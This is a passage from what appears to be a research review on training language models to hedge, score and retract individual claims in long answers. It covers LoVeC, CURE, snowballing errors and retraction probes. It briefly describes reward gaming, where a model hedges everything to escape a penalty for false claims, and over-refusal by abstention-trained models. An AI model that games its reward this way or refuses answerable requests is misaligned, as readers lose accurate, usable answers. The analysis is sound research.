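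A model's hedges could still be informative if it used each one consistently, even in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence when it used that word, then checked how well this average predicted its confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 within a dataset but 0.26 on a different one, so a word like "probably" doesn't reflect the same level of confidence on every dataset.

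Most models ranked their expressions in a fairly similar order across datasets, but only because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of them. When they removed it, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether these models hedge at all than from which hedge they choose.

Training can improve the match. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each question and added a hedge to each one according to how many of the others agreed with it. Fine-tuning OLMo2 13B on these answers raised its faithfulness on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78. But the trained model described more than half of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". For example, it named a film's director and called the claim almost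 impossible. This wording is odd, because low agreement between a model's answers is a reason to say "I don't know" but doesn't make the answer impossible.

These training answers nearly always contained a single claim, and Eikema and colleagues leave long text to future work. They also point out that a model can hedge faithfully and still be confidently wrong. If the model always gives the same wrong birthplace for Elling, its answer will be worded as certain.

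Liu and colleagues come closer to testing transfer. They used reinforcement learning on short PopQA questions to train small models to attach a confidence score to each sentence, and another model then turned the scores into hedges. The average faithfulness of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.82, and the method worked about equally well on long solutions to mathematics problems. However, an earlier supervised stage had already taught the models to score every sentence in answers of various lengths, including long ones. The tests also didn't include biographies.

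### When a model hedges everything

If a model is penalized for false claims but not for hedges, it can avoid the penalty by hedging everything. LoGU guards against this by checking whether hedges are justified, but the check is weaker on subjects where the model is often wrong. About 60% of Mistral's original claims in biographies were false, so even hedges placed at random would often count as justified. On LongFact, only 14% of the original claims were false, so having 54.6% of hedges justified is much better than random placement would achieve.

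A proper scoring rule answers this objection better because it also penalises needless doubt. If the model has a 95% chance of being right about Elling's nationality and names one alternative, conveying 95% scores −0.20 on average and conveying 50% scores −0.69. The faithfulness measure likewise penalises hedging on a fact the model always gets right.

Neither measure penalises tedious writing, so a paragraph can be perfectly faithful even if every sentence begins with "It is likely that". Liu and colleagues found that Eikema and colleagues' method tended to produce such repetition in long text. Liu and colleagues' rewriting step varies the wording to suit the whole answer, and people preferred its output in at least 95% of comparisons on diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context.

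In Yang and colleagues' human evaluation, annotators found answers most helpful when the model's training data had 20% hedges. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency fell noticeably. Annotators valued hedges about essential details, such as a person's date of birth, which suggests that hedging a few important details helps readers more than hedging throughout an answer.

### How readers understand "likely"

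Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if the reader interprets it differently from how the model was trained to use it. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same expression as a higher probability when it describes a common event than a rare one.

Training methods differ in the probabilities they assign to hedging words. When Band and colleagues scored biographies, they told the grader to read "possible" as 30% and "likely" as 75%. Eikema and colleagues used "possible" for confidence between 40% and 55%, and "likely" for 55% to 70%. A model trained on Eikema's scale would call a claim "likely" at 60% confidence, but a grader using Band's scale would read that as 75% and mark it as overconfident.

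Sentences without a hedge are also ambiguous. In examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident each sentence sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a sentence saying that something "might have been" on a certain date from 45 to 65. They rated a plain statement about where two people first met from 70 to 85, well short of certainty. If readers already discount plain statements, they will see a smaller difference between a hedged claim about Elling's prize and a plain one about her nationality than the model's confidence would justify.

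Models differ from people, and from one another, in how they use these words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. They found that models often attach much less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that the meaning of "possible" varied more across models than that of any other expression, and that a few models translated between words and numbers no better than chance.

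Duan and colleagues interpret each model's hedges separately, using its record of right and wrong answers to fit a confidence value to every expression. This helps software interpret the text, but a person reading Elling's biography won't have those values. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead treats each hedge as a range of perceived confidence and rewrites answers with hedges whose range fits the target confidence.

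Another response is to choose words or numbers that readers interpret the same way. Band and colleagues' model often gave percentages, and its calibration held up with human readers. That test avoided much of the problem, because the researchers selected readers who had interpreted unambiguous examples correctly and told them to take the text literally. Still, the hedges seem easy to change. When Eikema and colleagues replaced their whole list of hedges with another, faithfulness was 0.80 instead of 0.78. A developer could train a model on a short list of expressions and publish what each one means, but this would help only if readers looked at the definitions.

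## Training models to give each claim a confidence score

Numbers avoid much of the confusion over words such as "likely", and short-form training can already teach a model to state its confidence in an answer. But a single score for a whole biography is little help. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response with four claims, three of them correct. A reader who knows only that the whole response has a confidence of 0.7 can't tell which claim to check.

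### Why the short-form reward works badly on paragraphs

The reward for a short answer depends on the model's confidence and whether the answer is correct. If a model samples several answers to "When was Marta Elling born?", some will give the same year with different confidences, and the one with the better confidence will get the higher reward. But sampled biographies contain different claims, so their rewards differ mostly because some have more true claims.

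Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, tried extending the short-form reward directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and the reward

R = Σ [zₖ + 1 − (zₖ − cₖ)² − ε],

where zₖ is 1 if claim k is supported and 0 if not, cₖ is the model's stated confidence in it, and ε is a fixed cost per claim.

Suppose ε is 0.6 and the model samples two biographies of Elling, each with eight claims. In the first, seven claims are true and all eight have a confidence of 0.95. In the second, five claims are true with a confidence of 0.9, and three are false with a confidence of 0.1. The second biography's scores separate true claims from false ones perfectly, but its reward is 8.12, while the first biography's is 9.28. GRPO then makes everything in the first biography more probable, including the 0.95 on its false claim.

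Rewarding calibration alone doesn't solve this. If every claim in both biographies had a confidence score of 0.95, the calibration part of the reward would be 7.08 for the first and 5.28 for the second, even though identical scores don't show which claims are doubtful. On average, the reward is still highest when confidence matches accuracy, but differences in content obscure this effect.

The results on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to produce hallucinations, fit this account. The joint reward raised accuracy from 78.1% to 82.2%, but AUROC only from 0.605 to 0.608. Sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of four raised AUROC to 0.620. About 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9, because once most claims are true, the model loses little reward by giving high confidence to all of them. Giving extra weight to the rarer false claims barely helped, and a reward for calibration alone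 left AUROC at 0.602.

### LoVeC: a score after each sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, had more success with a similar reward. Their method, LoVeC, trains a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with evidence and also scores it from 0 to 10. With both scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward for an answer of n sentences is

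r = (λ/n) Σ [1 + (fᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ))/M],

where fᵢ is the fact-checker's score for sentence i, cᵢ is the model's confidence, and λ and M are constants that set the scale. This is the logarithmic rule from linguistic calibration, applied to every sentence instead of to one question about the paragraph.

Because fᵢ can be a fraction, a middling confidence can mean two things. If a sentence gets Elling's nationality and employer right but her year of birth wrong, the fact-checker might score it 7, which makes 7 the ideal confidence. But 7 is also the ideal confidence for a sentence with a single claim that has a 70% chance of being true. A reader would want to treat those two sentences differently.

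The formula also doesn't penalise a statement just for being false. "Elling was born on the Moon" with a confidence of 0 would earn as much as a true sentence with a confidence of 10. In practice, Zhang and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on paragraphs about entities from *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, starting with a supervised stage that taught the format. They then trained one version using GRPO with the reward above, and another on preference pairs. Both answers in a pair contained the same sentences, but the preferred answer had the fact-checker's scores and the rejected one had random wrong scores.

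Zhang and colleagues tested the models in two settings. In free-form tagging, the model writes an answer and scores it as it goes. In iterative tagging, the model receives a finished text and adds a score to one sentence at a time, so that every method scores the same sentences. The table shows results for iterative tagging on biographies, which weren't in the training data. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidence scores matches the order of the fact-checker's scores, where 1 is a perfect match. LUQ, the strongest earlier method, samples several answers and measures how much they agree.

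| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for a score | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| LoVeC, supervised stage only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| LoVeC with preference pairs | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

LoVeC ranks sentences far better than an untrained model asked for a score, but only about as well as LUQ. Its large advantage over LUQ is in calibration error, which is easier to fix than ranking. Abbasli and colleagues rescaled Mistral-7B's confidence scores and cut its ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.241 to 0.057 without changing its AUROC of 0.554. Similar rescaling might close much of LUQ's gap. LoVeC's clearer benefit is speed. It needs only one answer and ran about 20 times faster than LUQ. Averaging the two methods' scores raised the rank correlation on biographies to 0.725,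 so each set of scores contains some information that the other lacks.

The GRPO result is hard to reconcile with Liu and Wang's explanation of why their reward failed. LoVeC also worked with a quadratic reward, though somewhat less well, so the logarithm doesn't explain the difference. LoVeC's answers were only about 130 words long, so fewer scores shared each reward, which may have made the signal easier to learn. Varying content evidently makes calibration harder to train with one reward per answer, but not impossible.

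LoVeC's gain comes entirely from the confidence scores. On *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, answers averaged 134 words before training and 131 to 134 afterwards, and average factuality went from 0.72 to 0.73 or 0.74. The trained model still writes false sentences but gives them lower scores. In one published example, it gave a confidence score of 2 to the false claim that doctors commonly treat stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disorder, with antibiotics for an underlying bacterial infection.

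The scores can also be badly wrong. In an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a US Supreme Court case on expert testimony, the model gave an 8 to the false statement that the ruling made a panel of court-appointed scientific advisers responsible for evaluating such testimony. Three sentences later, it gave a 10 to the correct statement that the trial judge acts as gatekeeper.

### From scored paragraphs to short questions

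Zhang and colleagues also tested whether LoVeC carries over to short-form questions. They compared it on TriviaQA with Rewarding Doubt, a reinforcement learning method that trained the same base model directly on that dataset. Rewarding Doubt used 174,000 training examples, while LoVeC used about 5,600.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting for a score | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.734 | 0.122 |
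| LoVeC, supervised stage only | 0.563 | 0.020 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.692 | 0.063 |
| LoVeC with preference pairs | 0.712 | 0.069 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.859 | 0.022 |

Training on paragraphs improved AUROC about half to three fifths as much as training on the short questions themselves. The training did transfer, but Zhang and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they describe LoVeC as closely approaching Rewarding Doubt. The supervised version had the lowest ECE in the table, but its confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

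The experiment trains a model on long answers and tests it on short ones, as in the more successful half of the *UNCLE* comparison. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the opposite direction, such as by asking the Rewarding Doubt model to score the sentences of a biography.

### CURE: changing the confidence and nothing else

Liu and Wang's solution, CURE, trains calibration and accuracy in separate stages. The model first reasons about what it knows and explains each confidence level. It then lists its claims, each with a confidence score. The worked examples used to create the training data include vaguer alternatives to doubtful claims. In an example about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the claim that police had killed two demonstrators the day before gets 0.4, while the claim that they had killed several gets 0.95.

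Training has four steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format. VeriScore checks the claims in about 3,000 sampled answers, and a larger model revises the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
3. Preference training improves calibration. The model samples four answers to each request, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected answer. The preferred answer makes the same claims, but with corrected confidences and reasons for them.
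4. GRPO improves accuracy. Each claim earns 1 − ε if supported and loses ε if not, with ε set to 0.6. The update applies only to the words of the claims and skips the confidence scores, so the model can't raise its reward by changing them.

The third step avoids the problem with sampled biographies because both answers in a pair make the same claims. The fourth step applies the claim-by-claim threshold for partial knowledge. A true claim adds 0.4 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true.

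When a user makes a request, the software discards every claim with a confidence below 0.8 and prompts the model to write an answer from the rest. If the model gave Elling's nationality 0.97, her employer 0.95, her prize 0.4 and her year of birth 0.05, the biography would contain only the first two. A user who wants more detail can lower the threshold without retraining the model.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results after each step. The untrained model doesn't state confidences, so Liu and Wang calculated them from the probabilities of the words in each claim.

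| Stage | Biography accuracy | Biography ECE | Biography AUROC | FactBench ECE | FactBench AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.162 | 0.541 |
| Format | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 | 0.137 | 0.563 |
| Relevant, checkable claims | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Calibration | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 | 0.136 | 0.667 |

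On FactBench, CURE improved both calibration measures. On biographies, accuracy rose by 20 points, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's better calibration on biographies to its low confidence, which matched its low accuracy. That could explain the difference in ECE but not in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. The untrained model's word probabilities ranked its biographical claims slightly better than the trained model's confidence scores did.

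This result depends on the model. For Qwen3-4B, AUROC on biographies rose from 0.513 to 0.672. All of these AUROCs are modest, though. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached 0.85 on long text, but it scored specific details and used different prompts. CURE's stated confidences may therefore miss much of the information about correctness in the model's activations.

Most of the accuracy gain on biographies came in the calibration step, where the paired answers made identical claims. This is probably because false claims got lower confidences, so the filter removed more of them for falling below 0.8. The step that directly rewarded accuracy added only 1.2 points. So for Llama's biographies, CURE seems to have improved accuracy mainly by leaving claims out, without ranking them any better than the untrained model's probabilities could.

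Liu and Wang give no claim counts for biographies, so it is unclear how much true content was lost. On FactRBench, which lists reference claims for each request, they found that CURE could match or exceed the untrained model's recall with higher accuracy, depending on the settings.

The paper's headline comparison on biographies is unsound. It compares CURE's 65.9% with 47.1% for the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a relative gain of 39.9%. But the 47.1% comes from the earlier paper's evaluation, in which the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.9%, compared with 45.7% in CURE's evaluation. Both methods improved on the untrained model's score in their own evaluation by about 20 percentage points.

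### Labels in the reasoning, and a comparison with abstention

Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, teaches reasoning models to label each step of their reasoning "reliable" or "unreliable". The answer that follows does not include any confidence labels.

VeriScore labels the training data by calculating the share of supported claims in each step. Steps at or above a threshold count as reliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. In a check of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers introduced no new information.

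The model trains on the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer. Smaller models then go through a second stage called distillation. They write their own labelled reasoning and answers, and training moves their word probabilities towards those of a larger model that has already learned the method.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores over five long-form benchmarks. The main score is F1 at K, where K is the median number of supported claims in all the models' answers on each benchmark. F1 at K combines the other two columns for each answer before averaging.

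| Training | F1 at K | Precision | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 60.2 | 79.4 |
| Abstention | 30.2 | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| Binary reward | 65.8 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| Labels and rewritten answers | 69.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| With distillation | 70.6 | 69.7 | 76.8 |

Abstention training more than halved the score, but this is only limited evidence against using it for long answers. The score counts a refusal of the whole request as zero, however little the model knows. Refusals presumably count as zero in the precision column too, since otherwise we would expect abstention to raise precision. If so, the abstaining model must have refused nearly half of the requests or more, unless the answers it gave became less accurate.

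Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because only 31% of the untrained model's claims in biographies were supported. If each supported claim earned a point and each unsupported one lost a point, refusing every biography would score higher than writing them. On F1 at K, however, the untrained model scores 18 points higher than the abstaining one on biographies.

What the abstention baseline shows about transfer also depends on its training data. *Only Say What You Know* cites two methods for this baseline, R-Tuning and UAlign, but its appendix on baselines describes only the two reinforcement learning methods. If the researchers trained the model on short questions, as R-Tuning usually does, then abstention did transfer to long requests, though crudely, since the model refused them outright. If they trained it to refuse long requests, the result isn't evidence about transfer.

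The labels seem to affect the answer. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in the reasoning, the answers grew longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rewritten answers without labels, which raised its score on biographies from 48.2 to 55.7, compared with 61.1 for the full method. More than half of the gain therefore came from imitating cautious answers, and the rest came from the labels.

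The answers also became much shorter. The full method shortened Qwen3-8B's final answers by 63% but its reasoning by only 12%. Recall at K fell by less than three points, but this metric doesn't reflect any true claims lost beyond the first K.

The best results came from counting a step as reliable if at least 40% to 50% of its claims were supported, which is a surprisingly low threshold. This is partly because the score used, F1 at K, can reward adding a claim that is more likely to be false than true. A developer who cared more about avoiding errors would probably want a higher threshold.

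### Learning claim confidence from a final answer

All the methods so far need a fact-checker to judge individual claims or sentences. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* tries to avoid this need in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes a solution in steps and states a confidence for each, but training checks only the final answer. The researchers combine the step confidences into one, by multiplying them or taking the lowest, so that they can apply the short-form reward.

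Multiplying the steps' confidence scores can hide overconfidence. If a wrong solution has ten steps with a confidence of 0.8 each, the product is only 0.11, so the overall confidence looks sensible even though every step has a high score. If the overall confidence is the minimum instead, the model has to give at least one step a confidence of 0.11 to get the same result, which encourages it to find the weakest step.

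GPT-5 judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. AUROC for steps rose from 0.617 before training to 0.741 with the product and 0.788 with the minimum. The share of correct steps didn't improve, so the gain was in calibration.

The researchers also used the factual questions in SimpleQA to test a model trained only on mathematics, and its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. This model had learned to give one confidence for a whole answer, so the test shows transfer between subjects, not from one claim to many. Its calibration was still poor, with an error of 0.459. Since it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, that error suggests an average confidence of around 50%.

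The claim-level version would be hard to apply to a biography, because a biography has no final answer to check. The outcome could instead be whether every claim is true, but then one false claim can keep the model from learning about the others. Suppose the biography gives a year of birth that is certainly wrong. A confidence of 0 for the year makes both the product and the minimum of the confidences 0, which correctly predicts failure. The confidences for Elling's prize and employer then don't affect the reward, so the model learns nothing about them.

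### What reaches the reader

| Method | Where the confidence appears | What the reader sees | Main source of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoVeC | After each sentence | Every sentence with its score | Better calibration |
| CURE | In the reasoning and a list of claims | Only the claims kept, with their scores | Fewer doubtful claims on biographies, and better calibration too on FactBench |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | On steps of the reasoning | An answer without scores | Fewer doubtful claims |
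| Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning | On each step of a solution | Every step, with doubtful ones highlighted | Better calibration |

Doubtful steps stay in a mathematical solution because later steps may depend on them. A biography usually still makes sense without one of its claims, so there is more freedom to show or omit doubtful ones.

If LoVeC worked as intended, its biography might say "Elling was born in 1953" with a confidence of 1 out of 10. The low score clearly warns the reader, but anyone who copies the sentence without the score would repeat a false claim. CURE would omit the year and show only high scores beside the remaining claims, so the reader couldn't tell that anything was missing. Calibration-Aware Generation would probably omit the year too, or make it vaguer.

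CURE could report the gap quite easily, because its list of claims already includes the year and its low confidence score. If the user had asked when Elling was born, the final prompt could instruct the model to write that it isn't sure of the year, instead of discarding the claim. Liu and Wang didn't test this.

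## Withdrawing or flagging a claim already made

CURE's software can discard a doubtful claim because the model lists its claims before the reader sees any of them. If a model instead writes a biography straight through and states that "Elling was born in 1953", it can only withdraw the year or cast doubt on it in a later sentence. Researchers call such a withdrawal a retraction.

Declining short questions gives a model no practice at withdrawing or flagging a claim, because it decides whether to answer before it has written anything. In a paragraph, the first usable sign of an error, such as a wrong year, may come only after the model has written it, as with the probes that score each fragment of text. By then the model is predicting its next words from text that includes the wrong year, so it may be more likely to continue with "she was 28 when she joined the institute" than with a correction.

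Training data seldom includes examples of withdrawing or flagging a claim already made. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words that can introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five ordinary sets of example answers, about 95% of answers contained at most one such word. In OpenThoughts3, a set of worked solutions from a reasoning model, the median was 170 per answer.

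### Snowballing errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that models generate further false claims to support a wrong answer. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The correct answer was the same throughout each set, so a wrong answer needed a specific falsehood to support it. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

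ChatGPT began its answers with "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. ChatGPT answered only 39.9% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 16.6%. When the researchers showed each model its own false supporting claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These rates may somewhat overstate the models' ability to recognize their errors, because the claims were all false and a model inclined to say "no" would score well.

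The researchers chose questions that a model can't work out in a single step, so a wrong first word was likely. Asking the models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so they mostly avoid this problem. But when the 2023 models still went wrong after reasoning, about 95% of their wrong answers contained a claim that they could recognise as false when checking it separately. A biography also has many places where one wrong word commits the model to a false claim.

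Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long answers from newer open models. In Qwen3-0.6B, 74% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80% of those that followed an unsupported claim, a factor of 1.08. In Qwen3-8B, the rates were 29% and about 50%, a factor of 1.71. The larger model made fewer errors in both situations, but one error was a much stronger sign that another would follow. The paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable fits only this relative increase, since the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smaller model to 65% in the larger one.

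Errors could also come in runs because some parts of a topic are harder than others. The pattern remained when Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, but this doesn't rule out difficult stretches within an answer. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which a stronger model guided the word choices between a false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors even though the first stayed in the text, but a model writing alone doesn't have this guidance.

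The model's uncertainty is less useful for detecting errors after the first one. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on follow-on errors than on the first error in a run, so a detector that relies on it would miss more of them. Chakrabarti didn't repeat the 2023 test of asking about each false claim separately, so we don't know how many of these errors the newer models would recognise.

### The same error in someone else's message

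A model may leave an error standing because it can't tell that the claim is wrong, or because nothing prompts it to object. To separate these explanations, Tsui put identical errors into either the user's message or the beginning of the model's own answer. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own instead of the user's. The average was 0.645 for 14 open models that don't reason before answering. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's errors would reach it only 28.4% of the time after its own. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct their errors but needed something to start the correction. Reasoning models had a small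 blind spot or none.

These were planted errors, mostly in arithmetic and mathematics. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally, including factual ones, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Much of the apparent reluctance to correct an answer could therefore be ignorance, and a cue such as "Wait" can't give a model knowledge it lacks.

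### When models retract

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied cases where a model has the information to recognize its mistake. They used questions that models often get wrong, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" or a request to name a child of a given parent. They then asked each model separate questions about the person it had named. If a model had named Hillary Clinton but separately said that she was born in Chicago, they added the example to that model's test set as a wrong answer it should be able to retract. They also added correct answers if the model got the separate questions right.

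The researchers then placed the answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They counted a retraction if the model immediately acknowledged that the answer was wrong or didn't fit the request, even if it didn't supply a better one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Wrong answers retracted, birthplace questions | Retractions that were justified | Wrong answers retracted, parent questions | Retractions that were justified |
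|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8 | 90.1 | 14.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2 | 88.2 | 2.9 | 96.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.0 | 91.3 | – | – |

The models rarely retracted an answer, but when they did, the answer was usually wrong. The 70B model did twice as well as the smaller model from the same family, but still failed to retract nearly half of its wrong answers.

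To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers from three other question sets. They call the probe's score the model's internal belief about its answer. On the new test sets, the score predicted poorly whether the answer was correct but predicted much better whether the model would retract it. So a model's activations while answering could resemble those for a true answer, even though it contradicted that answer when asked separately.

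The researchers then steered the models along this belief direction by changing the activations only at the last fragment of the answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the birthplace questions. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, given that half of the 1,202 examples were correct.

| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted |
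|---|---|---|
| No change | 26% | 3% |
| "is" added after the answer | 57% | 12% |
| Steered towards "incorrect" | 93% | 87% |
| Steered towards "correct" | 1% | 0% |
| Steered according to a separate correctness probe | 74% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% |

Steering towards "incorrect" made the model retract nearly all its answers, whether right or wrong. This is good evidence that the direction controls retraction, but steering along it doesn't make the model any better at finding errors. For that, the researchers needed another probe to choose which way to steer for each answer.

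Part of the effect came from the model continuing to write. Without steering, Llama stopped right after the name in 74% of cases. Steering towards "incorrect" reduced this to 0.2%, and the model often then mentioned a birthplace or profession that showed the name was wrong. Adding "is" also made it continue, and more than doubled retractions on the birthplace questions but not on the parent questions.

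Attention accounts for much of the rest. Attention weights set how much a model draws from each earlier position, and value vectors carry the information it draws. On the prompts that ended in "is", Yang and Jia copied either the weights or the value vectors from a steered model into an unsteered one. Copying the weights raised retraction of wrong birthplace answers only from 57% to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%. Steering therefore works mainly by changing how the model represents its answer, and much less by increasing its attention to that answer.

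For fine-tuning, they ended every training example with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The probe then tracked correctness more closely, and the old steering directions still worked, so training seems to have improved an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. But the model also learned to judge every answer it gave, which is closer to the confidence scores that LoVeC writes after each sentence than to occasional retractions. The model also withdrew about a quarter of its correct answers.

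### How close this is to a paragraph

These tests closely resemble biography writing in one respect, because the model has already written the false claim and nobody has asked about it. A biography also requires the model to keep writing, and doing so helped Llama on one of the two question sets.

The kind of error is less similar. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model could refute from other facts it had learned. When a model writes that Elling was born in 1953, it has no other year to check the claim against, so at best it could add that the year is uncertain. In these tests, three measures of ordinary uncertainty barely predicted retraction, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53. A model that has become good at retracting answers it can refute might still neither withdraw nor flag Elling's year of birth.

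Yang and Jia leave long answers to future work and suggest starting with lists, such as 15 politicians born in New York City. Their one test on longer text used 188 mathematics solutions in which Llama had made a mistake. Steering the model towards "incorrect" around the mistake led to the right final answer in 38% of cases. Steering it the other way also did so in 18%, so some of the gain came from disturbing the model in either direction.

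### Training models to correct themselves mid-answer

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on examples that give a wrong solution, apologise and then give the right one. Later work has mostly applied the idea to reasoning and safety. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to write a special marker after a wrong step in a reasoning problem, then return to an earlier point. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses one marker for the type of safety violation and another for how far to go back.

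*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model on examples that contain a harmful passage and its replacement, but computes the loss only on the edit, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful passage. The training data also includes ordinary answers, so that the model doesn't learn to correct every answer. Limiting the loss in this way would also be useful for factual claims. In a biography, one could show the model "Elling was born in 1953" and train it only on the withdrawal that follows.

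Some evidence suggests that trained self-correction carries over between subjects. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that contained corrections. More than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, and the model's blind spot on arithmetic and mathematics fell by 76%. But no published work seems to have tested whether models can be trained to correct themselves mid-answer when writing factual paragraphs.

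Software can also revise the text before anyone reads it. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) checks the partial answer as the model writes and resamples suspect fragments. In one example, replacing "24" with "It" turned a false response into an accurate one. This avoids a visible retraction, but it works only if the check detects the error in time.

### Listing the doubts at the end

A model can instead finish its answer and then report what may be wrong with it. In the prompt format of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer, analyses where the answer could be wrong without trying to fix it, and states one confidence level for the whole answer. For a biography, the model needs to name the particular claims that may be wrong.

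UNIT, a method from Wu and colleagues, trains a model to list its uncertain claims below its answer. It is the main example of this kind of report tested on factual long-form text. The tests covered 500 biographies and 500 entities from *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*. Adding the list didn't significantly change the answer's accuracy or helpfulness.

But the lists were little better than chance at picking out the false claims. In a biography with ten false and ten true claims, a list might name three of the false ones and two of the true ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may give users more to fact-check.

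More reflection may not help. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that reflection in long reasoning could reinforce false claims while the model's confidence in them rose.

### What a late correction costs

A reader may copy Elling's year of birth from the first paragraph and never reach the list of doubts. Other sentences before the list may also depend on the year. If the biography says she joined the institute at 28, withdrawing 1953 leaves that age in the text. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports a similar problem in chains of AI agents, where a false figure becomes part of a narrative and then a conclusion. With the same tools, checking at each handoff instead of only at the end reduced the share of errors that survived by 42 percentage points. By analogy, a flag beside the year should work better than one at the end.

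Current scorers may not reward a model for withdrawing or flagging a claim. VeriScore's extractor is given only one sentence after the one it is processing, so it could detect an immediate retraction but would treat a claim withdrawn three paragraphs later as an ordinary false claim.

A reward that does recognise retractions can encourage guessing. Suppose a true claim that stands earns 1 point, a false one that stands loses 1, and a retracted claim scores 0. If a model retracts 85% of its false claims and 24% of its true ones, like the fine-tuned Llama, a claim with probability p of being true earns on average

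0.76p − 0.15(1 − p).

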